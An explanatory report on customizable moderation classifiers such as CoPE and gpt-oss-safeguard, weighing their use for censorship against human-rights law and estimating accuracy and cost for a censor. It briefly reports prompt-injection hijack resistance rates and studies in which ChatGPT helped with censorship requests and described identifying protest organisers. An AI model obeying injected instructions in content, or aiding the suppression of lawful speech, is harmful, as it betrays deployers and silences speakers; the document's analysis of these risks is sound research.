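# Customizable moderation classifiers as tools of censorship

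## What is a policy-following classifier, and when is using one censorship?

A moderation classifier is a computer program that labels a piece of content, such as a forum post, as breaking a rule or not. Online platforms use classifiers because their users post far more than human reviewers could read. Whoever runs the program decides whether to remove a flagged post, rank it lower in the feed, send it to a human reviewer or leave it up. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), which presents a moderation model of the same name, describes how the first automated tools matched posts against lists of banned words and fingerprints of known files, and how models that learn from examples came later.

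### Two kinds of classifier

The older kind of learning model is the fixed-taxonomy classifier. Its makers choose a list of harms (hate speech, sexual content, self-harm and so on), collect thousands of posts that people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable, and train the model to reproduce those labels. The makers don't give the model the written policy that guided the labeling. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how such a classifier instead infers the rules from what the flagged examples have in common. Changing a rule therefore requires new examples and retraining.

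A policy-following classifier, also called "bring your own policy", takes a policy and a piece of content and judges whether the content breaks the policy. OpenAI's example is a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which none of the usual harm categories covers. The forum's owner could write: "Flag any post that offers or asks for cheating software for online matches. Do not flag posts that report a cheater or discuss cheats in the single-player game." A post asking who has an aimbot (software that aims for the player) that still works online breaks this policy, but a post complaining about losing to an aimbot does not. If the owner later decides to ban single-player cheats too, they can edit the policy, and the new rule applies to the next post.

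OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The model returns its reasoning along with its verdict, so the forum's owner can see how a badly worded rule led to a mistake. Policy-following models were still uncommon then. When Chakrabarti and colleagues compared eleven moderation systems, they found only three that deliberately took a policy as an input: gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian, and STAND-Guard, which its makers had not released. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than its model on the rule that classifier was trained to apply.

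Policy-following classifiers are appealing because people want to enforce rules that vary widely. A tutoring site needs different rules from a dating app, and services such as Reddit and Mastodon leave much of the rule-making to their communities. A model with somebody else's list of harms built in works badly for all of them.

Three parties matter in any such system. The provider is the organisation that builds and releases the classifier, which is OpenAI in the example. The deployer runs the classifier and writes its policy. In the example this is the forum's owner, but it could also be a company or a government ministry. The affected speaker is the person whose post gets the label. Speakers choose neither the model nor the policy, and may never learn that either exists. Marlena Wisniak, a human-rights lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, told Hendrix for *Considering the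 Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (2025) that users who want to contest a decision may not know whether to contact the platform or the company behind the model.

How much the provider knows about any of this depends on how the model is released. A hosted model runs on the provider's or a cloud company's servers, where staff can monitor its use and cut a customer off. An open-weight model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, is a set of files that anyone can download, run and modify without the provider's involvement.

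### Floors and ceilings

A provider might want to restrict what a deployer's policy can do. If the concern is that deployers will forbid too little, the provider can set a policy floor, which is content that the classifier flags whatever the deployer writes. For example, the game forum's policy covers only cheating, but a floor could make the classifier also flag posts there that sexualise children. The provider can also set a policy ceiling, a limit on what a deployer's policy can make the classifier flag, to guard against deployers who forbid too much. A classifier with a ceiling might not flag criticism of a government, even under a policy that lists such criticism as a violation.

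A fixed-taxonomy classifier flags the harms on its list and nothing else, so an official who wanted it to find jokes about the president would have to retrain it. The list unintentionally sets something like a minimum and a maximum for what the classifier flags. A policy-following classifier is trained to apply whatever policy it receives, so the official would only have to type a sentence. OpenAI presents this openness as its product's main advantage. Developers can apply any policy, including their own, and the announcement doesn't describe anything the classifier must always flag or any limit on what it can be told to flag.

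### Moderation, censorship and Article 19

Enforcing a forum's rule on cheating is moderation. Someone whose post is deleted loses very little, because another site will accept the same words and the forum never promised to carry them. Censorship is the suppression of speech that people have a right to, by someone with the power to keep it from its audience. Applying that definition requires deciding which speech people have a right to and who has that power, because the software does not determine either.

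The usual reference for the right itself is Article 19 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty that had 167 member states according to UN News (2011). The article's first paragraph protects the right to hold opinions, without exception. The second protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart all kinds of information and ideas, including ideas that many people find deeply offensive. The third lets states restrict expression on certain conditions, which lawyers call the three-part test. The fullest guide to these conditions is *General comment No. 34* (2011), in which the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent body that supervises the treaty, explains how it interprets Article 19.

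A restriction must have a basis in law. The law must be public and precise enough for people to know what they may write, and it must not leave officials free to suppress whatever they choose. The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim from a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must be necessary and proportionate as well. The state must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and use the least intrusive means that would work.

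A law against insulting the head of state fails on necessity. A parliament can enact and publish one, though a word as loose as "insult" may leave people guessing what is banned, which is already a defect. The government can also cite one of the listed aims, protecting reputation. But the UN Human Rights Committee considers that an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty, that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism and political opposition, and that the law should not punish an offence more severely merely because of who the target is. A president harmed by a lie can go to court under the same defamation law as everyone else.

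A ban on threats of violence, by contrast, can pass the test. Legislators can define a threat narrowly, the ban aims to protect the person threatened, and the connection between the words and the harm is very direct. Such a ban may even serve free expression, because the Committee wants states to protect journalists and others from attacks meant to silence them, including threats to their lives. But the ban can still be misapplied. If the police or a classifier treat "I'll kill my brother if he eats my lunch again" as a threat, the ban restricts speech that endangers nobody. The Committee requires proportionality both in the law itself and in how authorities apply it.

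That demand matters for automated enforcement because the policy a ministry gives a classifier is at best a paraphrase of a statute. If officials paraphrase a narrow statute broadly and keep the wording secret, the resulting deletions have no proper basis in law, even if the statute is sound. The Committee also expects states to justify restrictions "in specific and individualized fashion", and it is hard to see how a government could do that for a few million posts flagged overnight.

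The UN Human Rights Committee considers bans on displays of disrespect for a religion, including blasphemy laws, incompatible with the Covenant, except in the cases covered by Article 20(2). That article requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Bans in those cases must still pass the three-part test. A state may not favour one religion over another, or believers over non-believers, or use such a ban to punish criticism of religious leaders or commentary on doctrine. A policy could therefore pass if it flags calls to burn down a mosque, but not if it flags jokes about a prophet.

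UN Secretary-General António Guterres reaffirmed in 2024 that blasphemy laws are incompatible with human rights, according to *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024) by Humanists UK, which campaigns to repeal such laws. Campaigns are still needed because a general comment is an interpretation, and the Committee cannot make a government repeal a law.

### What binds a company

Human-rights treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on businesses, according to *The UNGPs*, an explanatory page for companies from the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework. A government that orders a platform to run a classifier is accountable under Article 19 for that order, but a platform that chooses to run one is not. The treaty affects the platform only indirectly, through the state's duty to protect people from private acts that impair their freedom of expression.

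The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because a deletion looks the same to the user whether a government compelled it or the company chose it. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) quotes a warning from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group, that governments could compel companies to enforce local speech restrictions with generative AI.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, set a softer standard for companies themselves. The principles create no new legal obligations. Under them, every business should respect human rights wherever it operates, over and above complying with local law. What a company should do about a harm depends on its involvement. A company that causes a harm should stop. A company that contributes to one should end its contribution and use its leverage over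 whoever else is responsible. If a company is connected to the harm only because a business partner used its product, it should still use what leverage it has, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

Under this scheme, a platform that deletes dissent at a ministry's request is at least contributing to the harm. A provider whose hosted model sorts the content is connected to the harm through its product and has some leverage, since it can close the account. The provider of an open-weight model has almost no leverage after releasing the files. It is also doubtful whether a stranger who downloads free files counts as a business relationship. The United Nations commentary defines the term to include any state body "directly linked" to a company's products, but this could be read either way, and the definition was written in 2011 without downloadable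 language models in mind. Wisniak still defends the human-rights approach, arguing that the alternative is companies' own ethics codes, which lack consistency and international legitimacy.

### The platform as editor

American constitutional law, by contrast, treats a platform's moderation as the platform's own speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to curb moderation by large platforms. The Texas law forbade them to "censor" a user's expression because of its viewpoint, which it defined to include blocking, removing, demonetizing and "de-boosting" that expression. Challenges to both laws reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

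The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services that the laws might cover. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless wrote for the majority that a company engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's posts under its own standards, much like a newspaper editor choosing what goes on the opinion page or parade organisers turning away a group of marchers. A state may not override those choices to get a better balance of views, even when platforms such as Facebook and YouTube carry nearly everything people submit. On this view, the Texas law interferes with free speech by restricting editing that Texas called censorship.

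How far this protection extends to AI is an open question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that if people decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and build an algorithm to do it, the First Amendment protects their decision. She was less sure about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it simply to remove "hateful" content, because perhaps no human being has then chosen which views to exclude. A policy-following classifier could fit either case, since a policy with three pages of definitions and exceptions looks very much like a human choice, while a one-word policy leaves most of the choice to the model.

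There are other reasons for caution. Justice Clarence Thomas, one of three justices who did not join Kagan's opinion, objected that the discussion was unnecessary to the outcome. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the decision as covering only curation that enforces a platform's own content guidelines. Even on that reading, a platform that uses a classifier to apply its published rules is doing what the majority protected.

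Suppose an employer runs a classifier over the staff chat with a policy of flagging any mention of unions. The First Amendment restrains governments and Article 19 binds states, so neither directly stops a private employer from doing this, though labour law might. Employees can still talk about unions at home, but the colleagues they need to reach are in the chat, and the flags go to someone who can dismiss them.

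A dominant platform has similar power. When one service carries most of a country's political conversation, removal from it cuts a speaker off from most of the possible listeners. The UN Human Rights Committee asks states to prevent undue dominance by private media groups for roughly this reason, and Kagan's opinion leaves room for competition law to do the same. Model providers can have such power too. In the interview with Hendrix, Wisniak gives the example of a model maker that treats pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content. Every platform that builds on the model will treat them the same way unless it makes the effort to change this.

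So it seems right to call some private suppression censorship, though clearly not the game forum's. The charge is stronger when the speaker has less of an audience left.

### A disputed word

Governments also disagree sharply about what counts as censorship, and since 2025 their most prominent dispute has been over the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Act requires platforms to remove illegal content and disclose how they moderate, and it requires the largest platforms to assess and limit the risks their services create. Platforms that violate it can be fined heavily.

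US officials call this censorship. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials in 2025, he called it unacceptable for them to demand that American platforms "adopt global content moderation policies" (TIME, *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media ‘Censorship’*). A State Department adviser called the Act "Orwellian". In December 2025 the department barred five Europeans from the US, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner and an architect of the Act. Rubio described the bans as action against a "global censorship-industrial complex". In a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025), he accused European "ideologues" of coercing American platforms into punishing American viewpoints.

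European officials deny the accusation of censorship. The European Commission (2025) condemned the bans, called freedom of expression a fundamental right in Europe, and claimed a sovereign right to regulate its own market. The ABA Journal reported that Breton replied, "Censorship isn't where you think it is". Some career opponents of censorship support the officials. David Kaye (2026), a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, answered Rubio in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* that there is no censorship and no viewpoint discrimination. In *USA*, a statement against the bans, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 urged European governments to keep enforcing the Act.

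The dispute reached the courts in September 2026, when the US Justice Department applied to support the social network X in seeking to annul a fine of 120 million euros. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the department accused the Commission of reaching beyond its jurisdiction to control American companies. A Commission spokesperson replied that it was enforcing its law objectively and had plenty of evidence.

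The fines give the American charge little support. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report, the three companies the Commission had fined by early December 2026 were X and two Chinese online retailers, Temu and AliExpress. The complaint against X that Cook and Chan describe was about its blue checkmarks, not anybody's opinions. Regulators considered the checkmarks a deceptive design that could expose users to scams.

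The better American argument is that a platform will tend to delete doubtful posts if it risks a heavy penalty for leaving illegal ones up and none for taking lawful ones down. If the platform also finds one worldwide policy cheaper than many local ones, European law ends up governing what Americans can read. The Act's yearly risk assessments, described in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), partly counter this incentive because they must address freedom of expression as well as illegal content. Whether that is enough depends largely on what the relevant law makes illegal. The three-part test can allow a duty to remove threats of violence but not one to remove insults to a president, whichever government imposes it.

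## Why does such a classifier enforce a repressive rule as readily as a harmless one?

A language model learns enough from internet text to guess fairly well which posts a moderator would delete. A classifier that relies on these guesses can do well on slurs and threats without using the deployer's policy at all, but it fails when a policy departs from common practice, as when a health forum allows frank questions about sex. Developers therefore try to train these classifiers to judge violations only by the written policy. The same training removes any learned expectations that might have kept a classifier from enforcing a ban on criticising a minister.

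### Training on contradictory policies

The best-documented example is CoPE, which Chakrabarti and colleagues built on Gemma 2, a fairly small Google language model. Each training example contains a policy, a post, and the correct label for that post under that policy. The same post appears repeatedly with different policies and different labels. One hate-speech policy might forbid even subtle slights against a long list of groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. A sneering remark about immigrants breaks the first policy but is allowed under the second. A model that relied on a general idea of hate speech would get one of the two labels wrong, so the model has to use the wording of the policy to get both right.

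Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote policies in seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity (incivility towards other people in a conversation). In each area they began with a moderate policy, with a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. They then shortened or lengthened the two lists to make four variants, ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five variants of each of these five policies with smaller changes, such as deleting one protected group from a hate-speech rule. Those areas had 15 to 25 policies each, and every policy had its own labels for the same posts.

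The method works only if each policy gives one clear answer. Under a rule like "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", the model could go back to guessing. The team therefore set a threshold of 0.9 for agreement between readers of a policy, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They define this as agreement among people, but the procedure they describe measured agreement between two sets of machine labels. They had one language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, and had SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, label the same posts under both wordings. People looked at the posts where the labels differed and revised the policy, repeating the process until agreement exceeded 0.9. Reaching the threshold therefore shows that SafetyKit labels posts similarly under two wordings, which is weaker evidence of clarity than agreement among human readers.

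This training procedure does not depend on whether a rule is good. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that whether the labels represent wise moderation decisions is "immaterial to the training process". They also chose policies that reflect no consistent set of values, because the model could have learned such values and stopped using the policy text.

The finished model takes a policy and a post and returns only 0 or 1. It gives no reasons, and it has no output to indicate that nobody should enforce the policy.

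An image classifier that hasn't been trained on contradictory policies can fail to follow a new one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes classifiers that were each trained on one of five policy levels and tested on all five. The first level counts every image as safe, and a model trained on it still called every image safe under the other four policies. Training at the opposite extreme severely reduced accuracy on the first two levels.

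### One changed clause

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and four to six short examples near the borderline. It suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, which is less than a page. Suppose a regional government writes such a policy to find threats against officials, and somebody posts: "The transport minister gave the bridge contract to his cousin, and now the bridge is shut." Whether the classifier labels this post a violation depends on one clause in the policy.

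| Clause on accusations | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Do not flag posts that accuse an official of misconduct. | 0 (no violation) |
| Flag posts that accuse an official of misconduct. | 1 (violation) |

This edit changes a list and leaves the post and the rest of the policy the same. CoPE's training data included smaller edits of the same form, in which removing one group from the protected list turned a violation into permitted speech.

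Some repressive rules fit this design badly. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out any criterion that would require checking whether a claim is true or inferring what its author intended. A ban on "false news about the government" requires checking truth, and a classifier can't verify whether a minister gave a contract to a relative. But an official can substitute a more repressive rule that is much easier to automate, by banning the claim whether or not it is true: "Flag any claim that a minister awarded a contract to a relative."

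### Reasoning before the answer

OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard differently. It first built an internal tool called Safety Reasoner through reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. OpenAI rewarded the model for labeling content under a policy as human experts did, which taught it to work out how a policy leads to a verdict. OpenAI's announcement does not list the training policies, so it is unclear whether they contradicted one another as CoPE's did. But as in CoPE's training, the reward measured whether the model applied a policy correctly, not whether anyone should have written it.

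gpt-oss-safeguard works the same way, with the reasoning coming before the verdict. In the bridge example it might note that the post accuses a minister of favouring a relative, find the clause on accusations, and return a 1. The deployer can choose how long the model reasons and can ask for a bare digit, the number of the broken rule or a short justification.

The policy goes into the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and the post goes into the user message. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that the company trained the models to follow the system message when the two conflict. A speaker therefore shouldn't be able to change the classifier's verdict by adding instructions to a post. But the larger model resisted only about 73% of attempts to hijack it through the user message, and the smaller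 one about 51%.

### How accurately the models follow a policy

The tests repeatedly use precision, the share of flagged items that break the policy; recall, the share of violations that the classifier flags; and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on posts and policy variants kept out of the training data, and compared it with GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI.

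| Test set | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech (Ethos, an outside dataset) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Toxicity | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |

CoPE is weakest on harassment, where nearly a third of the posts it flagged broke no rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the cause is the data or the subject itself. If it is the subject, CoPE could also be less accurate at enforcing a ban on insulting officials, which resembles harassment more than any other category in the table. All the tests were in English. The test policies were also closely related to the training policies, so the scores show that CoPE can apply a new rule about hate speech, but not how well it would apply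 a rule about blasphemy.

OpenAI's headline internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, one of the company's leading models at the time. Under such scoring, a model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). Both models did far better on two public datasets that need one judgment per item. They reached an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, and 79.3% (larger) and 79.9% (smaller) on ToxicChat, a collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot.

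An outside test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), produced worse results. It gave models 1,000 chatbot conversations with long policies and asked exactly which rules each conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules per policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model named the right set in 38.6% of cases. That fell to 2.0% when the policies included exceptions and conditions, and to 0.2% when they used invented concepts. GPT-5.5, the best general model overall in that test, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. Much of the difficulty came from the length of the policies. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant context, gpt-oss-safeguard's scores rose to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%.

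Moderation policies often protect speech through exceptions. A fair ban on threats needs exceptions for jokes, quotations and news reports, whereas a repressive blanket ban on naming an opposition leader needs none. These classifiers may well enforce the blanket ban more accurately, although that is an inference from how the rules are written, not a measured result.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a test much like the bridge example. They took content that broke a policy, deleted only the rule it broke, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. DynaGuard, a classifier built for custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard evidently still based its verdicts on what harmful content usually looks like. The test did not cover CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard,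 so it remains uncertain how reliably changing one clause flips their labels. Li and colleagues treat the failure as a defect and trained their own model to correct it, pairing the examples with constantly varied lists of rules. Any developer who wants to sell to platforms with unusual rules has the same reason to make a classifier follow the written rules more closely.

### Political rules and changing rules

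All of these tests concern ordinary harms and safety rules, not bans on political criticism or religious dissent. The nearest evidence comes from Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*. They collected English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020, including tweets censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, and trained small language models to predict which countries had censored a given tweet. The two best models, with only about a billion parameters each, reached an F1 of about 93%. They did best on France, at about 95%, and worst, at about 86%, on India and Russia, which had far fewer examples.

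Much of the censorship that the models reproduced was political, so even a small model can learn the patterns in political censorship. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini sort the censored tweets by type, politics was the largest category for India and Turkey, while hate speech and other harmful content was the largest for Germany and France.

But these models learned from thousands of labelled tweets, which makes them much closer to fixed-taxonomy classifiers than to policy-following ones. Larger general models without this training did poorly, with overall accuracy between 18% and 54%, though GPT-4o reached 80% on Turkey. The trained models also relied on the names of specific people, groups and events, such as a religious group in India. Such a classifier is of little use against a new scandal until someone has labelled examples of it. With a policy-following classifier, the censor could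 add the new name to the policy, but the study cannot show whether the labels would then be as accurate.

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, gave more than 20 general-purpose models 2,000 texts and four sets of rules, each for a different setting. The rules for shopping reviews forbade all insults, while those for a live chat about video games banned only a few kinds, such as insults about gender. GPT-4.1's precision was 72% on the shopping rules but 51% on the gaming rules, so about half of what it flagged under the gaming rules was allowed. The models were apparently reacting to how offensive the words sounded.

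Contradictory training is meant to correct that kind of failure. Dong and colleagues tested only whether models will permit content they were trained to treat as unsafe. A censor needs a model that will flag harmless content, such as a polite petition, because the policy forbids it, and the results don't show whether the models would do that.

The other paper, *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. It describes a system for detecting "male-female opposition", the company's term for posts that set men and women against each other. The system stores up to 40,000 past posts with their labels. For each new post, it retrieves the 16 most similar ones and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. Moderators change the policy by relabelling stored posts, without retraining a model or rewriting a prompt.

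To simulate a policy change, the researchers added exemptions that changed the correct labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. Afterwards, the system's precision and recall stayed between 74% and 88% across four levels of risk. A general model that received the policy as text scored only 39% to 57%, which suggests that a written policy can be a poor substitute for examples when the offence is subtle and locally defined.

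One exemption shows how close such a rule can come to politics. Posts that explain the law are exempt only if they do not connect it to real events, social phenomena or public controversies. A general explanation of domestic violence law could therefore lose its exemption if it were tied to a case in the news. This exemption has the same form as any other clause in the policy, such as the exemption for posts about missing a former partner.

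### Would a model refuse?

General-purpose chatbots refuse some requests, so a classifier built from one might refuse to apply a repressive policy. No published study appears to have tested this for policy-following classifiers. The closest figures are from SafePyramid, where the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model refused 0.5% of cases and the smaller one 4.0%, compared with 7.9% for GPT-5.5. The policies there were ordinary safety rules, so they probably didn't cause the refusals. Fraud and sexual content in the conversations may have triggered them.

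OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss-safeguard refuses harmful requests when used as a chatbot, and it almost always avoided unsafe answers on the company's standard tests. These results are little evidence of how safely it labels posts, because the tests check the model's output for hateful text or illicit advice, and a label of 1 on a post about a bridge contains neither.

Other research on general models supports this, though none of it is conclusive. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT complied with 8 of 18 requests for help with disinformation and censorship. When asked about a government tool for suppressing protest, it declined to help but then described how such a system would identify organisers. The purpose of these requests was often explicit, whereas a moderation policy can read like any other house rule, and the classifier may receive one post at a time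 without any indication of who is asking.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused 42% of anti-government requests even when the requests had little potential to mobilise people. The researchers also asked the models in the study to classify political texts by that potential, this time in Chinese. Three models completed the task without refusing, and they correctly identified criticism that called for no collective action 95.2% of the time. A model's reluctance to write about politics evidently does not predict whether it will classify political speech. However, the classification task was neutral and did not involve enforcing a ban.

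An operator's instructions can also shift a model's apparent politics. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) found that a simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of 17 models give more authoritarian answers. They measured written answers rather than classification labels, but deployers also put their policies in the system prompt. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes a related kind of deference, in which models decline to help users get around a rule without considering whether the rule is just or the authority behind it is legitimate.

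Researchers could easily test whether a classifier enforces a repressive rule as readily as a harmless one. They could write pairs of policies that match in length and clarity, one forbidding accusations of bias against a football referee and the other forbidding accusations of corruption against a minister, and compare how many violations the classifier catches under each. CoPE can only answer 0 or 1, so it could refuse to enforce a policy only by giving a wrong label, which a deployer checking a sample of the labels would see as an ordinary error.

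## How much work does it save a censor, and what does it leave unsolved?

A classifier that can apply any rule it is given helps a censor only to the extent that it replaces work the censor would otherwise pay for. Before language models, automated censorship needed lists of banned words, posts that people had labelled, engineers to build classifiers from those labels, and many human reviewers.

### What a written policy replaces

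Most automatic censorship relied on keyword lists. *Service-Level Censorship*, by Batke and Edelson, describes how software on Chinese platforms checks posts against a list and either removes a match or sends it to a person. Some terms count only in combination. A reviewer at a large search engine told an interviewer that "concentration camp" isn't sensitive on its own but becomes so next to "Xinjiang". Platforms mostly have to compile these lists themselves. Batke and Edelson think this suits the government, because platforms that have to guess what to censor may delete more than they need to, and they can't excuse leaving a post up by saying that an official list omitted it.

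Word lists are bad at exceptions. In August 2023 the Chinese authorities ordered platforms to delete all content about a band called Slap and its songs, except posts that criticised the band. A filter with the band's name on its list would delete the criticism too.

A classifier trained on examples can do better, but someone has to collect the examples. In a small study, *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship*, Ze (2025) sampled posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, each marked as censored or not, split them into phrases, and fitted four logistic regressions. These simple statistical models give each phrase a weight and combine the weights into a probability that a censor will remove the post. They have no weight for a phrase that wasn't in their examples.

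Platforms used people to make up for weak software. *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) found automatic filters on two-thirds of the Chinese social media sites it surveyed, and tens of thousands of human censors reading what the filters held back. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) counts more than 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship-related work in China between 2015 and 2022. Full-time censors earned on average over 1,000 yuan less than people in similar jobs, and employers mostly required only that applicants could read and understand instructions.

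That is also roughly what developers train a policy-following classifier to do. The order about Slap has the form of a policy, with a list of violations and an exception, so an official could give it to a classifier almost unchanged. A written policy can therefore replace much of the keyword list, the labelled training posts and the retraining. Someone still has to decide what to forbid, and engineers still have to connect the classifier to the platform. A careful deployer also needs a labelled sample to measure how often the classifier is wrong. How many reviewers the classifier replaces depends on its price and its mistakes.

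### A worked example of the cost

Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day. Its policy is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the average post is 100 tokens, and the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. These inputs are illustrative. Providers charge different prices for text going in and text coming out, so the sum is:

Daily cost = posts × [(policy tokens + post tokens) × input price + reasoning tokens × output price]

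OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, lists *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, the smaller version of OpenAI's classifier, at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. At those prices, the platform would pay $8,250 a day to send 110 billion tokens and $6,000 to receive 20 billion, for a total of $14,250 a day, or about $5.2 million a year.

Most of the input is the same policy, sent 100 million times. CloudPrice's *GPT-oss-safeguard-20b*, a page on a price-comparison site, lists a rate of $0.037 per million tokens for repeated text. CloudPrice's *GPT OSS 20B Safeguard* lists Amazon's lower rates for batches of work that can wait. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, is at the other end of the market. Its prices come from Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks them.

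| Set-up | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, standard | $0.075 / $0.30 | $14,250 |
| The same, with the policy at the repeated-text rate | $0.037 for the policy, otherwise as above | $10,450 |
| The same, in batches on Amazon | $0.03 / $0.10 | $5,300 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | $8 / $40 | $1,680,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, with the policy at the repeated-text rate | $0.40 for the policy, otherwise as above | $920,000 |

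At ten seconds per post, reading them all would take about 278,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for some 35,000 people. The small classifier does an hour of that work for about five cents at standard prices. The search-engine reviewer in Batke and Edelson's account said that frontline staff each inspect more than 10,000 items a day. At that pace, 10,000 people would be enough, and the classifier would do each person's daily work for about $1.43. At the ten-second pace, GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $6 an hour at standard prices, which a low-paid reviewer might well match. The saving is therefore very large only if a small model is accurate enough.

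The price of having a model read text has fallen quickly. A 2023 estimate put the cost for GPT-4 at $7.20 for 120,000 words, about what the New York Times publishes in a day. A fast human reader would need more than six hours to read that much. The small classifier can now read it for about a cent, not counting the cost of processing the policy and generating the reasoning.

But no large platform pays people to read everything. Platforms use keyword filters to select what reviewers see, so the software saves far fewer than 278,000 hours of paid work. The censor instead gains coverage, because software can now judge every post in context. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, expects language models to improve both "the efficiency and granularity" of control, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*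 (2025).

Small censors may gain more than large ones. *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China* (Green, Sprott and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with unfunded mandates, haphazard local organisation and gaps in what local party committees can control. At the standard rate, an office that monitors a million posts a day would pay about $143. A county that could never have hired engineers or night staff can probably afford that.

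OpenAI's classifier handles only text. The Open Technology Fund's research found that companies with short-video and live-streaming platforms were among the top recruiters of censors, because multimedia is the hardest content to moderate. Those platforms would have to transcribe speech or pay for a model that can process images. A censor that runs the model itself also needs chips, and Green and colleagues note that many of China's tools for monitoring opinion rely on imported American processors and cloud computing.

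The amount of text will also grow. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that she doesn't know whether censorship will become cheaper overall, since the same models that sort posts also write them. The Open Technology Fund found no evidence that earlier advances in text or image analysis significantly affected the hiring of censors between 2015 and 2022, but most of those advances came before models could follow a written policy.

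Even if classifiers replaced every human reviewer, the saving might barely show in a state's budget. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent about $198.5 billion in 2019 on "stability maintenance", its term for keeping public order. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, says it is unclear whether AI has reduced that spending.

### The authoritarian data problem

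The cost example doesn't measure whether the labels are right. One reason they might be wrong is specific to repressive states, where people who fear punishment don't write what they think and censors delete much of what they do write. A classifier that learns from examples then has few examples of the speech the censor most wants to find. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, his 2023 essay with Margaret Roberts, adds that data from democracies can supply what a repressive state's own data lacks.

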